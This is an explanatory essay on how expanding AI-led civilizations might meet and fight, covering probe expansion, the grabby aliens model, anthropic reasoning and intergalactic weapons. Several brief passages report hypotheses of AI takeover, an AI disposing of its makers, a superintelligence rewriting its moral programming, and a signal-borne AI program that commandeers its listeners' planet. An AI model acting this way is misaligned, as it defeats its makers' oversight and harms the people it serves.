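# Conflict at first contact between expanding AI-led civilizations

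## What does it mean for AI-led civilizations to meet?

An AI-led civilization is one in which AI systems make the main decisions, whatever values those systems serve. Nobody has observed one, and research on how two of them might behave at first contact is nearly all theory and modelling. It draws on astronomy, game theory and AI safety.

In the central case, two civilizations arise independently and far apart. Each eventually lets AI make its main decisions, and each keeps settling new galaxies and holding them. After about a billion years, both span many galaxies and their frontiers touch. Neither can expand further in that direction without taking something the other holds or wants. They might agree on a border, fight over it, or try to extort concessions from each other.

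### How a civilization comes to span galaxies

The usual measure of civilizations this large is energy use. On the scale the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, a type I civilization can use the energy available on its planet, a type II civilization can use the output of its star (about 4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun), and a type III, or galaxy-scale, civilization can use the output of its galaxy (about 4 × 10³⁷ watts). Humanity has not yet reached type I. An expanding civilization is one that keeps settling new star systems or galaxies and holds those it has settled.

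Travel between galaxies looks feasible on paper with self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes, which land on an asteroid or planet and build copies of themselves from the material there. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how humanity could do it. Machines would first take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, so the job would take 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, would then fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy, using at most six hours of the Sun's output. Each probe would coast for most of its flight, brake with an on-board rocket, land, replicate, build a new swarm and fire a second wave at the stars around it.

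How far the probes get depends on their speed, and the braking rocket limits the speed. Armstrong and Sandberg considered these combinations:

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Launch mass | Farthest reach, as a present-day distance | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | about 4 billion light years | 116 million |
| 80% | nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | about 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
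| 99% | antimatter | 5 kilograms | about 13 billion light years | 4.1 billion |

The payload is the weakest part of Armstrong and Sandberg's argument. They assume a 30-gram replicator, including its AI, based on what acorns and bacteria can do, and nobody has built anything like it. But their conclusion depends little on this figure. With a 500-ton replicator, the size in a cautious 1980 design, the launch would take up to 11,400 years of solar output, still a short time compared with a flight of billions of years. They show that known physics permits such a project, but not whether anyone would want it.

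The reach is finite because the universe is expanding. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, writes the progress of an expansion front as

dχ/dt = u / a(t)

where u is the speed of the front relative to the galaxies around it, a(t) is the factor by which space has stretched, and χ is distance with the stretching divided out. As a(t) grows, the same speed buys less and less χ. In the far future a(t) will grow almost exponentially, so the total that a front can ever cover adds up to a fixed limit. Light has such a limit too. Some pairs of civilizations, if they exist, will never meet whatever they do.

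Light lag, the delay that the speed of light sets on seeing, messaging or hitting something, also affects how each civilization governs itself. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gives an example in a 2026 podcast episode on war in space. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, so a question and its answer take 5 million years. A capital can't govern with delays that long, so a civilization of many galaxies can hold together only through the things its settlements carried at launch, namely their goals, their rules and the design of whatever minds are in charge.

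### Who decides, and for whom

A civilization can have AI without being AI-led. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) lists three possible outcomes once a species has built AI: the AI remains a helper and the species keeps control, the two continue in parallel and both have real influence, or the AI takes over and biology hardly matters any more. A takeover produces an AI-led civilization by any standard, but a civilization is just as AI-led if its AI governs on its makers' behalf and to their full satisfaction.

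An AI is human-aligned if it pursues goals its human makers would endorse, and misaligned if it pursues goals they would not. Either kind could lead an expanding civilization. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) points out that an AI hostile to its makers could dispose of them and then launch its own wave of probes. These terms need care when applied to an alien AI, which could serve its own makers faithfully and still want nothing that a human would recognize as good.

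Such meetings are a concern partly because of suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. A galaxy-scale civilization would have the means to cause suffering on that scale, through indifference or to carry out a threat. 80,000 Hours lists s-risks among its emerging priorities.

### Would the other side be AI-led too?

The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilization humans encounter will probably be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least the breadth of human ability. Naudé forecasts that scaling up present methods will produce an AI that can improve itself, that runaway self-improvement will then lead to superintelligence, and that within about forty years the superintelligence will become the single highest authority on Earth. Perhaps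 millions of years later, it will spread through the galaxy. Naudé then applies the Copernican principle, the assumption that Earth is nothing special. If the forecast for Earth is right, other planets have probably followed the same path, some of them starting hundreds of millions of years earlier.

This is a questionable use of the principle, which normally extends observations from Earth to places where nobody has looked. Naudé extends a forecast, and a rather specific one that includes a runaway and a single winner. Even if the forecast comes true, the evidence will come from only one planet. Naudé presents the argument as a thought experiment and concedes that human-centred bias may be distorting it.

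Still, the conclusion requires much weaker assumptions than Naudé's. It is enough that civilizations hand over to machines at some point, at any pace, and that the machines then last. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue along these lines in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. Human technological civilization is a few thousand years old at most, and machines may overtake it within a century or two, but the machines could last for billions of years. If the organic phase lasts 10,000 years and the machine phase a billion, an encounter at a random moment has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling in the organic phase. The historian Steven Dick had already described a universe where machines are the predominant intelligence in a 2003 paper, which *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*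 builds on. Turchin and Denkenberger allow that AIs might be unstable and end themselves, in which case these odds would no longer hold.

In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) compared the two kinds of intelligence using the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in a galaxy by multiplying the rate of star formation, a series of fractions (stars with planets, planets with life and so on) and the average lifetime of a civilization. De Visscher drew random values for each term, over 100,000 times per run, separately for biological and artificial intelligence. For AI, De Visscher included the extra requirement that a species first build it, but assumed a median lifetime of a million years, compared with a thousand for biological intelligence. AI dominated 48% of the simulated galaxies and biological intelligence 16%,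 and the rest were empty. For the visible universe, AI's share was 99.5%.

These figures are much less decisive than they look, because De Visscher counts AI as dominant wherever it occurs, however many biological civilizations are nearby. In the simulation, AI and biological civilizations are about equally common. In a variant with equal lifetimes, biological civilizations were roughly a hundred times as numerous, yet AI still "dominated" 48% of galaxies. De Visscher justifies the counting rule on the grounds that AI would spread orders of magnitude faster than the species that made it. That may well be right, but it is an assumption of the model rather than a result.

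It is also the best part of the case, at least for civilizations that cross between galaxies. The philosopher Susan Schneider notes in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020) that an AI can run in many places at once, is easy to back up and can survive conditions that biological life cannot, including interstellar travel. A 30-gram replicator is too small to carry a crew, and because of light lag, whoever is in charge on arrival cannot ask home for instructions. The machines would therefore make the decisions at least until they had built somewhere for biological settlers to live. The settlers might then take over.

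Machines might not bother to expand. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that old biological motives will become largely irrelevant once a civilization is postbiological, and Rees and Livio imagine electronic minds leading quiet, contemplative lives. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) cautions more generally against projecting human experience onto far more evolved minds. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), however, a civilization does most of its computing at home but still sends cheap probes and archives to nearby stars. Kipping also relays a standard warning against the "monocultural fallacy", in which an explanation requires every civilization to make the same choice.

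Civilizations that stay at home never reach a frontier, so we can learn little from their habits about the ones that do. The objection would damage Naudé's conclusion only if machines lost the urge to expand while biological species kept it, because the civilizations at the frontier would then be biological. That seems less likely than the reverse, since the trip is so much easier for machines, but this is a guess about motives. The case for AI leadership is therefore fairly good for a civilization that already spans galaxies, but a good deal weaker for one whose signals a radio telescope might pick up from a nearby star.

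### Four kinds of meeting

Naudé worries that an old civilization will find Earth while Earth is young. It might attack out of fear, as in the dark forest hypothesis (the idea that civilizations do best to hide and to destroy any others they find), or to take resources first. Earth would be an easy target. Wiblin describes a species with everything on one planet, whose orbit is predictable billions of years ahead, within range of the lasers that a type III civilization could build. The two sides would have little to bargain over, because Earth would have almost no power. But the period of danger is short. Turchin and Denkenberger suppose that civilizations lie a billion light years apart and expand at half the speed of light, and that humanity needs another 1,000 years to master the energy of its star. They put the chance of another civilization's expansion reaching Earth in that time at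 two in a million. (Dividing 1,000 years by the two billion that the expansion takes gives 0.5 in a million.) Naudé recommends faster AI development as a precaution against alien AI, but such low odds are a weak reason to follow that advice.

Wiblin, drawing on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, considers a different case, in which two mature civilizations meet at a border. Each is a type III civilization in its own galaxy with nothing useful left to invent, and neither can travel faster than light. Both can do harm, and both have a great deal to lose. Each can also offer the other something, even if only restraint. This is the main case because the outcome could depend on how the two sides bargain. If each held many galaxies, the main difference would be that only their outer settlements would meet, while the rest would lie millions of light years behind.

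Some civilizations may only ever exchange signals. Probes that fly at half the speed of light will never reach some galaxies that a message can, and even civilizations whose frontiers will eventually meet could exchange signals long before they do. Turchin and Denkenberger describe the worst case for a naive listener. The message starts with a beacon and a language course in pictures, followed by bait such as advanced technology, and then the blueprint of a simple computer and a program to run on it. The program is an AI that uses the listener's planet to send the message on. This attack works only on a civilization that has computers but no advanced AI. Mature civilizations can still use signals to make offers, and to make threats about what they will do inside their own territory.

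Two branches of one civilization could also meet as near strangers. Settlements from a single launch spend millions of years with hardly any contact, and *What to do in a vulnerable universe* points out that the speed of communication affects both how anyone could govern such settlements and how far their cultures diverge. The two branches would at least share an origin, and perhaps records of how each other's AI began. Such a meeting could happen even if life arose only once. After enough drift, the border between the branches would be like one between any two mature civilizations.

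### The chain of claims

A frontier in the remote future gives us a reason to act now only if five claims are true, each of which presupposes the ones before it. Someone who gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 3%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much is at stake and what else the same effort could achieve.

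1. A meeting happens. Two expanding civilizations, or two estranged branches of one, come within reach of each other before cosmic expansion separates them for good. Estimates of when range widely and depend on how often such civilizations arise.

2. Conflict is possible. De Visscher assumes that two AIs which met would each try to absorb the other's intelligence and would end up merging. Naudé, who cites De Visscher in support of the view that advanced aliens are AIs, expects a threat to human survival. People can evidently start from much the same picture of alien AI and arrive at opposite guesses about its conduct.

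3. The conflict is costly. Costly conflict is conflict with an outcome to which every party would have preferred some available alternative. A war that ruins both sides is the plain example. Wiblin expects little of this, on the grounds that a prepared galaxy is so hard to conquer that attacking it would not pay.

4. The dispositions of the AI affect what happens. If physics and incentives settle the matter, values drop out. Wiblin's example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips: it would get more of them by converting and defending its own galaxy than by invading the next one. Dispositions matter more where the incentives leave room for spite, or for mistakes about what the other side will do.

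5. People can shape those dispositions now. Whatever developers instil in AI systems this century would have to survive every later redesign, over a span that may run to billions of years. Schneider observes that a superintelligence could rewrite the moral programming its makers gave it.

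## How likely is a meeting, and when would it come?

Whether two expanding civilizations ever meet depends mostly on how common they are and when they start. Researchers estimate both from indirect evidence: how long evolution took on Earth, when humanity appeared in the history of the universe, and the absence of any visible sign of alien technology.

The best-known estimate comes from the "grabby aliens" model of the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls a civilization grabby if it expands at a steady speed, lasts until another such civilization displaces it, and visibly changes the regions it controls. In the model, species like ours, which see no sign of aliens in the sky, do not arise inside those regions.

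### Hard steps and humanity's early arrival

The model builds on work by the physicist Brandon Carter, who in 1983 described the path from dead matter to civilization as a series of steps. Some are hard, meaning that the average wait for them is much longer than a planet stays habitable. Most planets never get through. The chance that a planet completes all n hard steps within a time T grows as

P ∝ Tⁿ

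Cancer follows the same rule, since a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations, each of which takes far longer on average than a human lifetime. If a civilization requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance of producing one.

Earth's history gives a rough value for n, the number of hard steps. On planets that complete all the steps in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however hard each one is, and the time left after the last step averages the same length. Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years, so each interval should last about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Both estimates are noisy and come from a single planet, and they differ by a factor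 of three. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last 2,000 times as long. If their planets stay habitable, nearly all civilizations should arise around these stars in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if some planets last a trillion years or more, humanity would be among the first 1% of civilizations to arise, given two or more hard steps. If no planet lasted more than 10 billion years, humanity would still be among the first 11%, given six hard steps.

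One proposed explanation for why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history is that civilizations like ours can only appear early. If expanding civilizations fill the universe within the next few billion years, they will leave nowhere for such civilizations to arise later.

### Estimating the rate and the speed

The power n is one of the model's three parameters. The other two are how often expanding civilizations appear and how fast they spread.

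To estimate the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. This works even if humanity never expands. They compare it to estimating a strange planet's gravity from how high you feel able to jump, without jumping.

The estimate of how fast civilizations expand is based on the fact that we see none in the sky. A visible alien region would typically look far larger than the full moon, so astronomers could hardly miss it. But if its frontier moves at nearly the speed of light, it arrives soon after the light that reveals it. The civilization has then already overrun most of the places from which it could be seen, and the observers who remain usually see nothing.

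The physicist S. Jay Olson had worked out this selection effect earlier. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, put it in two formulas:

share of space still empty = exp(−αv³s)

expected number visible = α(1 − v³)s

Here α is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, v is their speed as a share of light speed, and s is the total space and time from which light could have reached us, with more weight on eras that favour life. If half of space is already occupied, an observer in the empty half should see about five expanding civilizations on average when v is 0.5, but only about 0.26 when v is 0.9, which gives a 77% chance of seeing none. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) describes a similar situation, an "extragalactic Fermi paradox" in which a substantial part of the universe is occupied but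 no civilization is visible beyond the Milky Way.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilizations, if they exist, spread at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe by volume, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. They count about 70 million galaxies, mostly small ones, in a cube 3.26 billion light years on a side. At that density, neighbours would start out roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. Two of their scenarios show how the timing varies:

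| | Six hard steps, half light speed | Twelve hard steps, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Start dates after the Big Bang (middle half) | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
| Wait from start to first meeting (middle half) | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Shortest 1% of waits | under 19 million years | under 6 million years |

The slower scenario fits our sky poorly. In it, more than three quarters of expanding civilizations can already see another one when they start.

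### Does humanity's date need explaining?

Olson's own models lack the hard-steps power law. They have two free parameters, speed and appearance rate, and Olson sets the timing by adding several billion years for evolution to estimates of when Earth-like planets formed. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) finds that humanity is only slightly early even if no civilization ever expands. The expanding regions still look much the same, and the review *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts them around a billion light years from us in Olson's model.

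A more damaging objection is that Hanson and colleagues change the group they compare us with. Tristan Cook made it in 2022, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Hanson and colleagues arrive at about six hard steps by comparing Earth with other planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years, but they find humanity early by comparing it with all advanced life, including life on planets that last for trillions of years.

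Cook shows that humanity's earliness is less puzzling if we stick to one comparison. If we consider only life on short-lived planets, six hard steps is a fair estimate, but humanity isn't especially early, because star formation is winding down and all such planets will produce their civilizations within about 50 billion years. If we consider all advanced life, our living on a short-lived planet is itself evidence against the combination of many hard steps and habitable long-lived planets, and our earliness is puzzling only if both hold.

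Hanson and colleagues defend the habitability of long-lived planets. Planets around red dwarfs, the longest-lived stars, are subject to flares and tidal locking (one side always faces the star), but they argue that these are obstacles mainly to life that follows Earth's path, and that ocean worlds would escape most of them. Their argument doesn't rebut Cook's point, which holds whatever the reason for expecting such planets to be habitable. The date of humanity's appearance is therefore weak evidence that a deadline is coming.

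The hard-steps premise is also disputed. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged it in 2025. If the long waits in Earth's history were delays that any similar planet would go through, rather than waits for improbable events, then n is smaller and fewer civilizations should arise late.

Kipping's 2026 model does not assume hard steps. From 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, each galaxy has the same small chance per year of launching an expansion wave. At a tenth of light speed, the universe would be half full today if one galaxy in a million had ever launched a wave. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. So it is possible to argue for neighbours without hard steps, but the model gives no date for a meeting. Kipping doesn't run it into the future because it leaves out the decline in star formation and the deaths of stars.

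### What our own existence tells us

How likely we think we are to have neighbours depends heavily on anthropic reasoning, or what we infer from the fact that we exist. Two competing rules for this are the self-indication assumption (SIA) and the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SIA, we reason as if we were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed, so we favour hypotheses on which more observers share our situation. Under SSA, we reason as if we were a random pick from the observers who do exist in some reference class, so we favour hypotheses on which our situation is typical of that class, even if the class is small.

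If we apply neither rule, a meeting looks unlikely. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, carries the full uncertainty about each term through the Drake equation and finds a large probability that there is little or no alien life.

Olson and Ord apply SIA. They begin with uncertainty of over a hundred orders of magnitude about how often civilizations at humanity's stage arise. SIA favours high rates, up to the point where expanding civilizations would leave no room for observers like us. Their equations imply that the occupied share of the universe today should average one half, whatever the speed of expansion. If a perfect survey of the sky found nothing, the average would drop to v³/(1 + v³), where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed, or about a third at 80% of light speed. Kipping's most favoured value under SIA is 63%. These figures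 resemble the 40–50% of Hanson and colleagues but hardly confirm it independently, since in all three models spheres fill space at random.

SIA also makes it less likely that our descendants will be at the meeting. It gives more weight to views on which more civilizations like ours exist, and there is room for more of them when fewer expand. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that half of civilizations like ours go on to expand and that only 1% do. Olson and Ord's rule divides the probability of each view by the share that expands. The 1% view then gets 98% of the weight, and humanity's chance of expanding drops from about 25% to 2%.

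Cook ran one model under both rules, with three sets of starting assumptions about how easily intelligent life arises. The table gives the resulting chance that we are alone in the observable universe, assuming that no expanding civilization is visible now:

| Way of reasoning | Life arises easily | Middle case | Life rarely arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
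| SSA, compared with observers in civilizations that haven't expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, compared with all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The choice between SIA and SSA matters far more here than the biological assumptions. Someone undecided between them should put the chance of neighbours a little above one half in the middle case. Cook finds that Hanson and colleagues implicitly used SSA, and that their conclusion follows under SSA only if planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life. If we were certain that they can, the earliness puzzle would return, and SSA would favour neighbours too.

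Cook prefers to ask which world we should bet on, given that any exact copies of us elsewhere will make the same choice. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should then act as if neighbours are nearly certain, while someone who cares about average well-being should act as if there are probably none. Lukas Finnveden had reached the conclusion about total well-being in 2019, and the same one under SIA.

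The expected date changes too. In Cook's simulated world that best fits our observations, about 7,000 expanding civilizations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, with neighbours about 4 billion light years apart. Light from the nearest would typically reach Earth in 1.5 billion years. In the world that Cook thinks someone who values total well-being should bet on, only 150 arise in the same volume, with neighbours about 14 billion light years apart, and the typical wait is 20 billion years.

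### Will anyone expand?

Even the near-certainty under SIA depends on Cook's assumption that at least one civilization in a hundred expands. Hanson and colleagues argue for expansion from natural selection. On Earth, species and cultures that settled new territory tended to multiply, whatever their individual motives, and local halts rarely stopped the spread over large areas. Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) treats expansion as an instrumental goal, a means of controlling as many resources as possible. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows that a wave of expansion would continue for billions of years.

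Waves of expansion might stall if probes have limited range, if settlement leaves large voids, or if some civilizations build machines to hunt others' probes. Kipping responds that an uneven supply of suitable planets should hold back machines less than biological settlers, and cites a study by Forgan which found that predators generally don't reduce the number of probes by much. That debate has mostly concerned travel within one galaxy. The gaps between galaxies are typically ten times as wide as the galaxies themselves, and a probe that could cross them still exists only as a calculation.

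The Ĝ infrared survey covered about 100,000 galaxies and found no civilization using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* objects that such a search would miss quiet machines. If so, we can infer little about the speed of expansion from the empty sky, and slower expansion becomes possible. Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could then look for long circular arcs, the edges of regions that differ only subtly from their surroundings. Olson accepts in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) that the models are also consistent with there being no expanding civilizations.

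Progress on Earth may provide evidence sooner. SIA strongly favours slow expansion, so Olson and Ord predict that engineers will struggle to reach the 20% of light speed planned for Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny craft to a nearby star. Finding that much higher speeds are practical would count against their use of SIA or their cosmology. Evidence that red dwarf planets can support advanced life would matter a great deal to anyone who reasons by SSA.

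### Where two frontiers meet

Suppose that two civilizations do expand, at the same speed in every direction. The geometry is simplest in distances with the stretching of space divided out. Call the distance between the home galaxies D and the radii of the two regions χ₁ and χ₂. The frontiers first touch on the line between the homes, when

χ₁ + χ₂ = D

The contact then spreads outwards from that point. If each galaxy goes to whoever gets there first, the border consists of all the points that satisfy

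d₁ − d₂ = χ₁ − χ₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the two homes. The right-hand side stays constant after both have started, because both radii grow at the same rate. It is the older civilization's head start. With no head start, the border is a flat plane halfway between the homes. Otherwise it is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the younger civilization. If the head start is as large as D, the older civilization reaches the younger one's home before it can begin to expand, and the two never meet as expanding civilizations.

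In the simulations of Hanson and colleagues, the earliest civilizations end up with the largest regions, and late ones fill the gaps between them. The researchers treat the borders as permanent only for convenience, and leave open whether neighboring civilizations would keep the peace or fight.

Settlements on the frontier get some warning before a meeting. If two civilizations a billion light years apart start expanding at the same moment at 80% of light speed, their frontiers meet after 625 million years, ignoring the expansion of space. The leading settlements first see the other civilization's expansion about 70 million years before that. Observers in the home galaxies can't see it until a billion years after the start, which is 375 million years after the frontiers meet.

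The two sides will probably have similar technology, even if one is billions of years older. This assumes that physics sets a ceiling on technology and that a civilization reaches it quickly compared with the time it spends expanding. Cook expects civilizations to be technologically mature by the time they meet. In the slower scenario of Hanson and colleagues, 99% of waits are longer than 19 million years, which would give technology a long time to mature. An older civilization would have more galaxies, but most of them would be too far from the border to help soon. If technology has no ceiling, or takes hundreds of millions of years to reach it, the older side could arrive with a decisive lead.

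Because each side's reach is finite, some pairs start too far apart to meet. With Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, two civilizations that start expanding today at half the speed of light will never meet if their homes are more than about 8 billion light years apart. At 80% of light speed, the limit is about 15 billion. Hanson and colleagues estimate a spacing far below both limits, which implies that nearly every expanding civilization would eventually meet another. In Cook's sparse scenario, where homes are 14 billion light years apart, many pairs would only just reach each other or would never meet.

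If Earth's descendants stay at home and SIA is right, other civilizations will take most of the galaxies those descendants could have had. Maxime Riché has studied what such civilizations might do with them. In either case, new contact eventually becomes impossible. Cook calculates that expansion at any speed stops by about 150 billion years after the Big Bang. After that, nothing can travel between groups of galaxies unless gravity already binds them together.

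## Would attack or defence have the advantage?

Whether a civilization tries to take galaxies from its neighbour will depend largely on how many resources that would take. A setting is defence-dominant if a prepared defender can hold what it has with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to take it. The essay behind Wiblin's podcast episode makes the fullest argument that intergalactic space is defence-dominant. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) works through a war between two galaxy-scale civilizations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda.

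Like Wiblin's version, Millidge's argument assumes mature technology and the light-speed limit. It also assumes that the two sides' resources are within a factor of ten of each other. Millidge concludes that, under these assumptions, a prepared defender survives and the attacker uses more resources than the conquest is worth. The two galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, closer than the average spacing of about 8 million light years at the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use. Greater distances help the defender.

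Some of Millidge's figures are wrong, one of them by a factor of more than 10,000, so it is worth redoing the numbers.

### Lasers

A civilization that surrounds its stars with energy collectors (Dyson spheres) can use the power to fire lasers. Intergalactic space is almost empty, so the beams lose very little energy on the way, and the civilization could time lasers at many stars so that their beams reach one target together. Millidge puts the combined power at 10³⁵ watts, only 0.25% of a type III civilization's 4 × 10³⁷ watts. The beams travel at the speed of light, so the target gets no warning before they arrive.

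Tearing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules. Millidge says the lasers would do it in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin says a few microseconds, but at 10³⁵ watts it would take about a millisecond, which is still too fast for anyone on Earth to notice.

The size of the laser is a more serious problem. Light spreads out as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is about

r ≈ 1.22 λL / D

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the aperture, meaning the mirror or array that sends out the beam. Millidge expects an aperture thousands of kilometres across to hit a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius. With a wavelength of 1 micrometre, a 300-kilometre spot at this distance needs an aperture of about 10¹¹ metres, or two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. A 5,000-kilometre aperture would make a spot with a radius of about 6 million kilometres. Oddly, Millidge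 gets the same physics right for telescopes, estimating that an array would have to be 100 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance to pick out a single kilometre in Andromeda.

An anonymous review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, corrects the mistake but goes too far, putting the necessary aperture at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres although its own formula gives 10¹¹ metres.

The correct figure makes the laser harder to build but doesn't rule it out. A swarm of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would be 3 × 10¹¹ metres across, so a civilization with Dyson spheres already has structures of the right size, but it would have to keep their parts aligned to a fraction of a micrometre. Even the small aperture would be dangerous to a planet. If a 5,000-kilometre mirror in Andromeda sent the whole output of one Sun-like star towards Earth, Earth would receive about 2,800 times normal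 sunlight, enough to melt its surface.

Defenders survive lasers by moving. Gunners in Andromeda see a target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can predict where a star or planet will be by then, but not where a habitat with an engine will be. If the habitat changes speed by 1 metre per second, it ends up about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from its predicted position, ignoring the galaxy's gravity. Covering all the places it could be with 300-kilometre spots would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ shots.

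The attacker could widen the beam instead. Spread over that whole area, 10³⁵ watts would still deliver about 900 times the intensity of normal sunlight, so a dodge of 1 metre per second wouldn't save a habitat from an attacker willing to use that much power on it. But the intensity falls with the square of the speed change, and at 100 metres per second it is about a tenth of normal sunlight. Even against the full output of a galaxy, a change of 1 kilometre per second is enough, which is small compared with the Sun's speed around the Milky Way of more than 200 kilometres per second. Lasers would therefore be of little use to an attacker with billions of such habitats to hit.

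Millidge's defender therefore moves away from the stars. It draws off their hydrogen ("starlifting") and distributes it among billions of habitats, which run on fusion and change course at random. Anything that stays near a star is expendable, and every mind has copies elsewhere. Millidge compares attacking such a civilization to "trying to punch holes in a fog". The rest of the argument doesn't depend on Millidge's suggestion of sheltering behind a black hole, which is bad advice. As the review points out, a black hole bends passing light inwards, so the beam could converge on whoever was hiding there.

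### Relativistic projectiles

A relativistic projectile is a better weapon against moving targets because it can steer. The attacker launches it towards the galaxy as a whole, and in the last 10,000 to 100,000 years of the flight it surveys the defender's habitats, picks one and homes in on it. It needs no explosive, since at 90% of light speed each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT.

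Unlike a laser beam, a projectile can give itself away before it arrives. If defenders spot it at a distance d from the target, the target's warning time is

t = (d/c)(1/β − 1)

where c is the speed of light and β is the projectile's speed as a share of it.

| Distance at which defenders spot it | Warning at 50% of light speed | Warning at 90% | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years (at launch in Andromeda) | 2.5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |
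| 100,000 light years (the width of a large galaxy) | 100,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 10 light years (a nearby star) | 10 years | 1.1 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 light hour | 1 hour | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |

Attackers can give defenders less warning by using faster projectiles. Going from 90% to 99% of light speed takes nearly five times the energy and cuts the warning time to an eleventh. Attackers can also make projectiles cold and dark, and hide the launches among their ordinary industrial activity. Defenders can place sensors far outside their galaxy and spread dust along the likely approaches, which would damage the projectiles and make them easier to see. Millidge thinks defenders would probably detect the projectiles, because fast, solid objects are so unusual in intergalactic space.

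Once defenders see a projectile, they can make it miss without destroying it. A laser can blind its sensors and push it sideways by burning off some of its surface. The review objects that this takes more than a nudge. For a million-tonne projectile at 90% of light speed, engaged one light hour away, it estimates that a push 100 kilometres off course would take about 10²⁰ joules. But the projectile itself carries about 10²⁶ joules, so even on this estimate the defenders use only a millionth of the energy the attacker did. The review also allows too much time for the push. It assumes about 4,000 seconds, the projectile's whole flight time over one light hour, but a target that relies on its own telescopes has only 400. Even if the push then takes 20 times the energy, the defenders still use less than a ten-thousandth of what the attacker did.

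The number of projectiles is a bigger worry. Millidge imagines barrages of up to quintillions. Assuming that each projectile, including guidance and engines, weighs one kilogram, a quintillion (10¹⁸) of them would together weigh as much as an asteroid 90 kilometres wide. Accelerating them to 90% of light speed would take 10³⁵ watts for little more than a second, if no energy were wasted. If defenders stopped all but one in a million, a trillion would get through, or a thousand for each of a billion habitats.

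Millidge suggests that a defensive installation powered by a Dyson sphere could engage hundreds or thousands of projectiles per second. With an installation at each of 100 billion stars, a galaxy could deal with a quintillion projectiles in under three hours, but only if every installation were in range, and an attacker would concentrate its fire where there were few installations. Dispersal also protects habitats less against projectiles than against lasers. The review notes that habitats give off waste heat wherever they are, and a projectile can home in on this heat. Deflecting a projectile may well take far fewer resources than launching one, but that doesn't mean the defenders would come through largely unharmed. Millidge accepts that their losses could be large over time.

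### Invasion fleets

To take over a galaxy, an attacker has to send something that can stop there, and stopping takes an enormous amount of fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket needs a launch mass of 35 tonnes to bring a 30-gram replicator to rest from half the speed of light. At that ratio, a 1,000-tonne warship would need a launch mass of more than a billion tonnes.

A fleet could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic sail against the thin gas between the stars, but the drag would produce a visible glow. A rocket's exhaust would be just as easy to see, because a braking ship points it at its destination. Either way, the defenders could have thousands of years to shoot at the fleet before it arrived. The fleet would then be fighting an established industrial civilization while its own supplies were millions of years away.

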